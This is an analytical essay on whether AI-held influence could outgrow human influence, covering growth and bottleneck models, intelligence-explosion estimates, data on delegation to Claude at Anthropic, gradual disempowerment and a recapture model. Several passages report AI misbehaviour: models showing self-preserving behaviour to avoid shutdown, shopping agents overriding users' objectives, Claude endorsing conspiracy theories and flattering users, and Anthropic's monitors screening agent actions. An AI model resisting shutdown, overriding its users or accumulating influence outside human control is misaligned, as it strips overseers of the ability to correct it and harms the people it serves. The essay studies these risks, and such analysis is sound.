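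Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. He imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double about once a month to match that. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the nine months should start after a burst of rapid progress in AI software, when faster doubling would be more likely. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in.

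He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He is unsure whether it would make that effort, and whether copying would keep its share of world output below 90%.

### From countries to AI systems

If the US or a single company outgrew everyone else, people would still hold the influence. Applying Davidson's analysis to AI-held influence requires treating AI systems as the leading country and people as everyone else.

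This substitution changes the result because the larger party grows faster in Davidson's equation. If people have 99% of resources and AI systems have 1%, and each side grows separately under the same equation, people's resources initially grow 99 times as fast. The AI share then shrinks towards zero. AI systems could outgrow people only if their k, the amount each dollar contributes to growth, were more than 99 times as large.

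Superexponential growth could therefore take AI systems from just over half of all influence to nearly all of it, but it doesn't explain how they would get from 1% to half. That requires a cumulative gap of about 4.6, half the total they need, which would have to come from something else, such as rents that nobody recovers or people spending more than AI systems do.

Trade would also help people at first. AI systems with 1% of all resources would depend on power stations and chip factories that people owned, so they couldn't credibly threaten to stop trading. Like a small country, they would need trade more than their partners did.

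People could copy whatever made AI-held wealth grow quickly, and software is easier to copy than a factory. But copying is a form of strategy-stealing, so it restores the human share of wealth only if people can align the systems they copy.

AI systems might coordinate better than countries do. American companies would undermine their government's plans by selling to foreigners, but a thousand copies of one AI system might all refuse any deal that would let people catch up. They would also have less reason to fear being left behind by other copies, because a copy with the same goals would use its resources for the same ends. But AI systems with different goals would face the same temptations and fears as the members of a trading bloc.

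AI systems might also be better able than any country to use resources in space, since machines can work there without air or food. If AI systems claimed most of the Sun's energy during a temporary lead, people could catch up technologically and still have a tiny share of output.

Even a huge share of output might not give countries or AI systems control. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the US can't dictate to Russia, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons.

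### When some tasks still need people

A bottleneck is something essential that limits output no matter how much there is of everything else. Suppose the furniture company makes chairs in ten steps, with ten workers on each step, and each worker can do one step on one chair a day. The company makes ten chairs a day. Machines then take over the first nine steps and do them instantly. If the 90 displaced workers go home, the company still makes ten chairs a day, because ten people still do the last step. If they all move to the last step, it makes 100. After that, better machines don't help, and output rises only if the company hires more people or its workers get faster.

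Few real tasks are this rigid. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the chair example, σ is zero. If it is below one, unlimited output from some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction s of total costs, output would be multiplied by

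(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. If cognitive work is a third of output, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3. But the result is very sensitive to σ, and output would more than triple if σ is 0.75.

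*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gets far larger gains from similar mathematics. If AI automates 90% of tasks and σ is one-third, its formula gives a 32-fold increase in output. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give only about a threefold increase, because they assume that no extra labour goes to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that everyone moves to those tasks, which multiplies output by another ten.

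Either way, automating a fixed set of tasks raises output only once, so the effect on growth depends on how quickly the automation happens. A 32-fold increase means growth of about 41% a year if it takes ten years, but only about 3.5% a year if it takes a century. Erdil and Besiroglu advise against relying heavily on this argument if their other arguments for explosive growth fail. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

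### Do bottlenecks last?

Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens if automation continues, and the long-run outcome depends on how many tasks still need people.

| Tasks that only people can do | Long-run growth | Share of income going to capital |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed few per cent, forever | Falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers improve | Approaches 0% |
| A shrinking fraction that never reaches zero | Keeps rising, though slowly if automation follows its historical pattern | Stays near 36% |
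| None after a certain date | Explodes | Reaches 100% |

Capital's share of income matters because AI systems could get most of their income by owning machines. If some tasks always needed people, workers would eventually receive nearly all income, so AI systems couldn't get a near-total share of it even if they owned every machine. Such permanent bottlenecks could therefore reverse a growth gap, at least for income. This protection would last only as long as at least one essential task still needed people.

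It may take a long time to tell which case applies. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines keep improving relative to workers as they have in private business since 1950, growth looks almost identical in all three cases for 75 years. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

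The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT reported twice the true rate of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

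Other recent models suggest that bottlenecks would be less lasting. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two kinds of feedback: discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation advances quickly enough.

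*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) explains how people could go from essential to almost irrelevant. At any given time, workers and machines may make each other more productive. But as data and capital accumulate, machines can do more tasks, until they have almost entirely replaced workers. If this is right, the fact that AI systems depend on people now is weak evidence that they always will.

These models differ mainly on whether the last few tasks will resist automation, and data on tasks already automated can't settle that.

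### Could AI research speed itself up?

An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. It could give whoever controls the best systems a large early lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether better software alone could cause one.

Much depends on whether the automated research workforce grows quickly enough to make up for discoveries getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

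Several things might prevent an explosion in AI progress. Experiments may need more computing power as AI systems get larger. If those needs rose in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests software couldn't cause an explosion by itself. Training runs can also take three months or more, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues still consider an explosion possible, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

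*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI systems would have to become more efficient as well as more capable. Without efficiency gains, the same computers can run only a fixed number of automated researchers, and progress can't keep growing exponentially.

Better chips, and more of them, could sustain the acceleration if software couldn't. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each factor alone would be enough: about 50% for software improvements, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for increases in chip production.

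Faster research might not transform the economy by itself. Trammell and Korinek review economic models and find that in nearly all of them, automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it. An AI system that improved its own software a hundredfold would still need customers, factories or money to turn its much greater capability into lasting economic influence, and it might have to get them from people.

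### Which side does a bottleneck slow?

A bottleneck that slows the whole economy closes the gap between AI and human growth only if it slows AI-held influence more than human influence.

Scarce inputs that people own would have this effect. Suppose AI systems ran factories, people owned the power stations, and the electricity supply could grow only 3% a year. The AI systems would bid up the price of electricity, so more of their revenue would go to people. But if the AI systems bought the power stations early, the same scarcity would make them richer.

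Human oversight could have the opposite effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls verification the "ultimate weak link" because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight holds back the rest. This is plausible for owners who insist on checking what their systems do, but an AI-held fund could skip the checks, as could an owner who didn't care about the risks. The bottleneck would then widen the growth gap even as it reduced economic growth. If human checking limited careful owners to 8% growth a year while AI-held funds grew 20%, the funds would go from 1% of the total to 99% in about 77 years.

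Weak links can also make destructive influence easier to get. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that someone could do great harm by using a powerful AI to damage one essential link, such as the financial system. AI systems might also be able to threaten an economy long before they could run one. Such threats would make a takeover easier, but they wouldn't give the systems a lead that kept compounding.

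### Britain after the industrial revolution

Britain produced about 1% of the world's output in 1500 and 8% in 1900, according to the figures behind Davidson's eightfold comparison. Today it produces about 3%.

By the share formula, Britain's rise required a cumulative growth gap of about 2.2 over 400 years, or roughly half a percentage point a year. It has since lost nearly half of that gain in about 125 years, at roughly 0.8 points a year, though it kept growing richer throughout this relative decline. Its rise is a weak precedent for a near-total share, because even at 8% its share was far below the majority a country needs in Davidson's model. The rise also took far longer than the industrial revolution, so it's hard to know whether a lead in AI would produce a similar increase.

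Britain lost its lead partly because other countries adopted its methods, despite its efforts to stop them. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and prohibited exports of machinery. But from the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country, and skilled workers left anyway. By the 1840s the policies seemed futile, and the government repealed them.

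Copying technology might not restore people's influence after AI systems had gained a lead. When a country copies a steam engine, its citizens own the engine and benefit from it, but people who copy an AI system benefit only if it does what they want. Trammell and Patel also argue that full automation would remove the main source of catch-up growth. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. If workers no longer added to output, a country that learned how to use the latest machines would still need the capital to buy them.

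### Franklin's trusts

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow by compound interest over 200 years. The cities were to lend the money to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time its fund would contain £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

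When the 200 years ended, Boston's fund had about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Small shortfalls in annual growth add up over that time. A fund meant to reach $18 million ends with $5 million if it grows just 0.6 or so percentage points a year more slowly than planned, and with $2 million if it grows about 1.1 points more slowly.

Fewer young craftsmen wanted the loans once factories had replaced many small workshops, and some borrowers didn't repay. These causes probably wouldn't hold back an AI-held fund for long. A capable AI manager could switch to better investments when the old ones stopped working, while still serving the fund's purpose.

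But even if everything had gone to plan, Franklin's trusts would have made the cities richer while remaining a negligible part of the American economy. By rough historical estimates, total American output in dollars also grew about 5% a year over those two centuries, largely because of population growth. To gain a larger share of the economy, AI-held funds would have to grow faster than the economy does.

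### Why family fortunes fade

The economist Thomas Piketty argues that when investment returns consistently outpace economic growth, the rich get richer far faster than everyone else. The magazine Commonweal contrasts this with the view that massive fortunes dissipate over time as heirs multiply. If every heir has three children and generations are 30 years apart, a fortune must grow about 3.7% a year, after spending and taxes, for each heir to be as rich as their parent. Dividing the fortune doesn't reduce the family's total wealth, but it gives the money to more people with different aims, some of whom will spend it. Copies of a single AI manager wouldn't split the money among different aims in this way.

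Evidence from Florence suggests that the advantage of having rich ancestors fades but does not quite disappear. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared the city's tax records from 1427 and 2011 by surname. People whose ancestors were near the top of the earnings distribution earned only about 5% more than people whose ancestors were near the bottom. Surnames are an imprecise guide to ancestry, so the real advantage may be larger, but it is still far smaller than six centuries of uninterrupted compounding would have produced.

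Large fortunes can still last for generations when nothing interrupts them. According to Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty*, Piketty contrasts the decades after the Second World War with the period before the First, when most wealth in North America and Europe was inherited. Two world wars, a depression and high taxes came in between. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make such shocks rarer by helping to make the world more stable. It could also give people more control over how their money is used after they die, or even let them avoid dying.

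It is less clear whether shocks would interrupt the growth of AI-held fortunes. Governments might tax these fortunes more readily than family fortunes, if they could find them. Wars would be a less reliable check, because a war that destroyed half of each owner's factories would leave everyone's share unchanged.

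## Is AI influence growing faster than human influence today?

No one has a good measurement of how fast AI-held influence is growing, so the growth rates in the examples so far are invented. Researchers and companies have measured several related things, but fast growth in one of them is easy to mistake for fast growth in AI-held influence.

There are four quantities to keep apart:

1. AI use is how many people and organisations use AI, and how often. A manager who asks a chatbot to compare two timber suppliers is using AI.
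2. Decisions made by AI are the choices people leave to a system. The furniture company's purchasing system makes one whenever it picks a supplier.
3. Resources directed by AI are whatever those decisions move, such as the company's timber budget.
4. AI-held influence is the part that no longer serves people and that they can't take back, such as money diverted from the furniture company that no auditor could recover.

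There is good evidence that AI use and the delegation of decisions to AI have grown quickly. It's much less clear how much money or computing power AI systems direct. There is almost no evidence that any AI system holds influence of its own, let alone that such influence is growing.

### AI use

In late 2025, AI use in American workplaces seemed to be levelling off. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Weighted by firms' number of employees, the November answers implied that about 11% of Americans were using AI at work, down a percentage point from before, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Jon Hartley of Stanford and his colleagues also found a fall, from 46% in June to 37% in September.

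The measured level of AI influence depends heavily on the question asked. Economists surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of the firms used some kind of AI. But @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that the executives themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and that roughly nine in ten firms saw no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years.

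More recent surveys show growth, mostly in how deeply organisations use AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. In August, the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for American small businesses, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes. (Owners who join such a programme may be keener on new technology than most.)

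| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that regularly use AI (McKinsey) | 88% | 89% |
| Organisations that are scaling AI across the enterprise (McKinsey) | 38% | 44% |
| Large organisations that are scaling AI agents (McKinsey) | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organisations that are scaling AI agents (McKinsey) | About 22% | 22% |
| Small businesses that use AI (Goldman Sachs) | 77% | 86% |

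People often use AI without delegating much to it. Only 15% of the small businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among those that used it, 18% used agents and 73% spent nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). An owner who asks a free chatbot to polish an advert and then decides whether to run it has given up very little control.

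### Delegated decisions

The rise in agents is better evidence of delegation, because McKinsey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. But the survey counts organisations rather than decisions, so a company with one agent that answers customers' emails and a company with 5,000 agents that buy timber could both count as scaling agents. Agents also remain uncommon within each business function. At most about 12% of respondents reported scaling them in any one function, such as IT or human resources.

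The financial effect has not grown either. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried to measure delegation from users' conversations. In February 2025 it classed 43% of Claude's use as automation, where Claude performs a task directly, and 57% as augmentation, where it works with the user. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that the distinction was subtle (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Nearly eight in ten of their interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The two figures describe different users, so they don't show that automation rose. An automated task may also be trivial, like translating a menu.

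Programmers have delegated more work to AI than most other workers have. By June 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was making 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main website where programmers share their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. This is a small example of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, and it gives the company a reason to have people review less code.

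### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

The fastest recorded growth in delegation is at Anthropic, which estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated none of the work as AL5.

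Claude did much of the measuring. One set of Claude agents searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) still gave the August figure at the end of October.

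In the share formula, going from 1% to 26% in six months means the odds rose about 35-fold. That requires a cumulative growth gap of about 3.5, or roughly 710 percentage points a year, compared with 10 in most of the earlier examples. If the odds kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead half of the work by October 2026 and 99% by about June 2027.

This is a poor forecast even of Claude's share of the work. The formula describes things that compound, like a fund that reinvests its returns, but tasks that Claude leads don't create more such tasks in the same way. The index rises when a task moves from AL3 to AL4, and more than 90% of the work was already at AL3 or above. If many of those tasks were about equally difficult, a slightly better model could move them all up within a month, without compounding. The remaining tasks might then be much harder, and the index could stall at 60%.

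AI research might feed back on itself, because a better Claude can help build an even better one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate this effect. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure. Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that best supported these conclusions from the published report, so readers can't fully check them.

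Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. These estimates describe individuals' speed rather than the whole company's, and there are also reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the company's survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

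The index also doesn't test whether Claude is better than human researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) makes this point about a rumour from October. An unnamed contact at Anthropic had told Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author, that AI would surpass human researchers within nine months. That happens to be close to the date the share formula gives for 99%, but Patel said the contact gave no details of the evidence.

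Even if Claude led 99% of the work, it might not hold any influence. Automatic lifts replaced nearly all lift operators, but passengers still choose where they go. At AL4, a person still sets the task and can reject the result, which corresponds to the second of the four stages at the furniture company. A rise in the index would be more worrying if people were also losing the ability to judge or stop the work.

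Competition between AI companies creates some pressure for AI influence to grow faster than human influence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its AI would improve itself, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to wear down human oversight.

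### People who let AI decide for them

People also hand over personal judgements to AI, which business surveys rarely capture. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic growth above a forest they care about. Or they might be short of time and let it write a public comment that doesn't express their view.

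Losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS can still get where they want to go.

A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of these ratings fell within one level of a human's. The filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

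| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

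These rates are low, but AI companies have many users. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem is concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

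Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and regretted it at once. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them when the conversation ended. The true rates are probably higher than the table shows, because a person who regrets taking advice may never come back to mention it.

There may be an upward trend. Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Conversations about risky topics also became more common, but this can't explain the whole rise, because the rates increased within those topics too. Signs of actual disempowerment increased in the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

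This is weak evidence about Claude's users in general. People who rate conversations are unusual, and the mix of people who do so may have changed. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, users will submit fewer complaints about them, and troubling conversations will make up more of the sample even if they haven't become more common. The researchers couldn't identify the cause and don't know whether the results hold for other companies' chatbots.

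Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more positively than average. They may therefore reward some AI behaviour that weakens their judgement, at least until they regret it. Ratings were much lower where people had clearly acted against their own values.

The study's main limitation for the compounding argument is that it measures something people can lose without an AI system gaining anything. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with the user. If it encourages one man's suspicions about his neighbours and another's conviction that he is a prophet, it leaves both worse off, but it pushes them in different directions and wins no support for any goal of its own. A model that nudged millions of people towards the same view, which nobody had chosen, would be a better example of AI-held influence, but the study wasn't designed to detect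 that.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a less direct connection, in which people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if their work reflects their values less faithfully. A growing share of important work could then drift away from what people care about, even while people were still nominally doing it.

### Who receives the money

Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than any fund in the earlier examples. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has told investors not to expect comparable growth in future.

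This money passes between people and organisations that people own, and Claude keeps none of it. If Claude did keep it, the argument's second premise would be easy to establish. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue. These customers keep whatever Claude produces for them.

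Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, more than half of its revenue for the period. Much of its computing comes from Amazon and Google, which are also among its largest shareholders. The company had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, but investors had supplied $141.1 billion since its founding, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, so the cash mostly reflects what investors expect from AI.

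Under the plan Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. A trust run by five people with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The other classes of share go to public investors, business partners and employees, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and none goes to Claude.

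In the share formula, Anthropic's revenue therefore adds to human influence, even if very few people end up holding it.

The company does resemble what the compounding argument describes in one respect, because it reinvests. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the company expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future. It has committed more than $500 billion to computing over a decade, and it can't back out of much of that spending. More computing power can produce better models, which bring in more revenue. If people ever lost control of that cycle, AI would hold a large and fast-growing stock of influence. At present the founders can stop the cycle, but they would still have to pay what they owe to other companies.

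### Resources that AI systems direct

Revenue measures how much people pay for AI, which could be very different from how much AI systems control. A company might pay $1,000 a year for an AI that manages a $10 million budget, or $10 million a year for one that only answers questions. There seems to be no public total of the money AI agents spend or invest for their users.

Computing power inside Anthropic is a better-documented case. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, far too many for people to approve one by one. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated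 review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

So AI systems already direct an expensive resource with very little human attention to each decision. Whether this is closer to the second or third stage of delegation depends on how good the monitors are. The block rate doesn't measure that, because it would be low if agents rarely misbehaved or if monitors rarely noticed. But Anthropic or the companies it rents from still own the computers, and people there can switch the agents off. None of these figures suggests that the agents kept any computing power for their own purposes.

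### Is there any AI-held influence yet?

A convincing case of AI-held influence would involve assets that an AI system used for ends no person chose, that no person could withdraw, and that lasted long enough to grow. A system having a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet wouldn't be enough. If its developer can empty the account, the developer holds the influence, as the pension trustees did.

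The available evidence is mostly about behaviour that could lead to AI influence growing faster than human influence. Anthropic has warned investors that its models may act in unintended or autonomous ways, and reports on its filing mention models that showed "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid shutdown. In Phelps and Ranson's experiments, shopping agents similarly overrode their users' objectives. Such behaviour makes AI-held influence more plausible in future, but resisting shutdown during a test doesn't give a system anything it can use to gain more influence.

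A lack of evidence that AI systems are gaining influence is more informative for some kinds of influence than for others. Large sums of money usually have a registered owner, so people would probably have noticed if an AI system had amassed billions of dollars for itself. Small gains are much easier to miss. If AI purchasing systems throughout the economy slightly favoured suppliers that used copies of the same AI, the extra cost might look like ordinary waste.

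A growth rate also means little for something so close to zero. A system that diverted $10 last year and $100 this year would have increased its takings tenfold, but that would be almost no evidence about whether it could go on to divert $1 billion. The claim that AI-held influence is growing faster than human influence is therefore untested, and rapid growth in delegation is not enough to establish it.

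The compounding argument would also predict a tiny share at this point, since a share that starts very small stays small for years even if AI influence grows much faster than human influence. During those years, the usual statistics on wealth and business would probably look much as they do now.

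## Would people notice the shift and be able to reverse it?

A gradual loss of influence would give people time to respond, but they would have to notice it and then reverse it through markets, governments and public debate, where they might already have lost influence.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting. These institutions also depend on people's work, thought and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. AI could end it by doing the work people now do. This wouldn't require any AI system to seek power, because companies and governments would replace people to keep up with their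 rivals.

In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because they do useful work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere by default, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes would also lose their force against a company that could run more copies of an AI system. If people owned the AI, the money would go to them, so at first workers would lose out but humanity as a whole would not.

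States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped push governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights. They compare an AI-funded government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state can ignore most of its citizens as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal. Norway shows that oil money needn't have this effect, although it was already a democracy when it found oil.

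Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from risks a coup. Obedient AI systems would remove that risk, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they start.

Ideas used to need human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could spread beliefs among themselves, even an ideology that was disastrous for people might last.

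Kulveit and colleagues' early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now slip into a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is also an example of people noticing an unwanted pattern and correcting it, since AI companies now usually modify their products to suppress the persona.

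Other cultural changes could be much harder to notice. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people can tell when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but that culture shapes what they want. If AI changed people's values, they might approve of the result. Sharma and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement.

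It would be hard to test whether this was happening, because values also change for good reasons. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Evidence that people's values had changed wouldn't by itself show that they had lost anything.

### How one loss could lead to another

People usually rely on one institution to correct another. A government can break up a monopoly, for example, and voters can replace the government. But a company can use its profits to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

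Correcting the shift in one area can make it worse in another. Suppose AI systems take most jobs, so the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This keeps people out of poverty, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it later stops listening to them, they can't threaten to stop working. Regulating AI-made culture would give the government more power over what people read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever was changing voters' minds.

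Workers with little property and no vote have won concessions in the past, which suggests that people can recover from a weak position. But their employers needed their labor, and AI might remove that need.

### Adding recapture to the share model

Recapture is the return of AI-held influence to people, through taxes, ownership rules, revoked authority or shutdown. As an illustration, suppose people take back a fraction r of all AI-held influence each year. If s is the AI-held share and Δ is the growth gap, then

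ds/dt = s × [(1 − s) × Δ − r]

The first term in the brackets is the AI systems' gain from faster growth, and r is what they lose to people. The two cancel when s = 1 − r/Δ, so the AI share settles there if r is smaller than Δ. The same calculation applies to the thrifty families who lose some of their wealth each year to heirs who aren't thrifty.

People might also find it harder to take influence back as they lose it. The simplest way to represent this is to make recapture proportional to the human share, so that people with half of all influence recover AI-held influence at half the original rate. The equation then becomes

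ds/dt = s × (1 − s) × (Δ − r₀)

where r₀ is the rate of recapture when people hold nearly everything. The table uses a growth gap of 10 percentage points a year and an AI share that starts at 1%.

| Recapture at the start, per year | Long-run AI share if recapture stays constant | Long-run AI share if recapture weakens with the human share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100%, passing 99% after 92 years |
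| 1% | 90% | Approaches 100%, passing 99% after about 102 years |
| 5% | 50% | Approaches 100%, passing 99% after about 184 years |
| 10% | Falls towards zero | Stays at 1% |
| More than 10% | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

If people recover a constant fraction of AI-held influence each year, they can lose much of their influence without losing nearly all of it. AI systems would reach a 99% share only if that fraction were below 0.1%. If people's ability to recover influence weakens as their share shrinks, influence no longer settles at an intermediate split, and any recovery rate below the gap between AI and human growth rates eventually leads to near-total loss.

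It could take a long time to find out whether recapture is staying constant or weakening. With recapture of 5%, the AI share of influence after 50 years is about 10% if recapture stays constant and 11% if it weakens. After 100 years, the shares are 38% and 60%. Even after 50 years of perfect measurements, people might not know whether they were going to lose half of their influence or nearly all of it.

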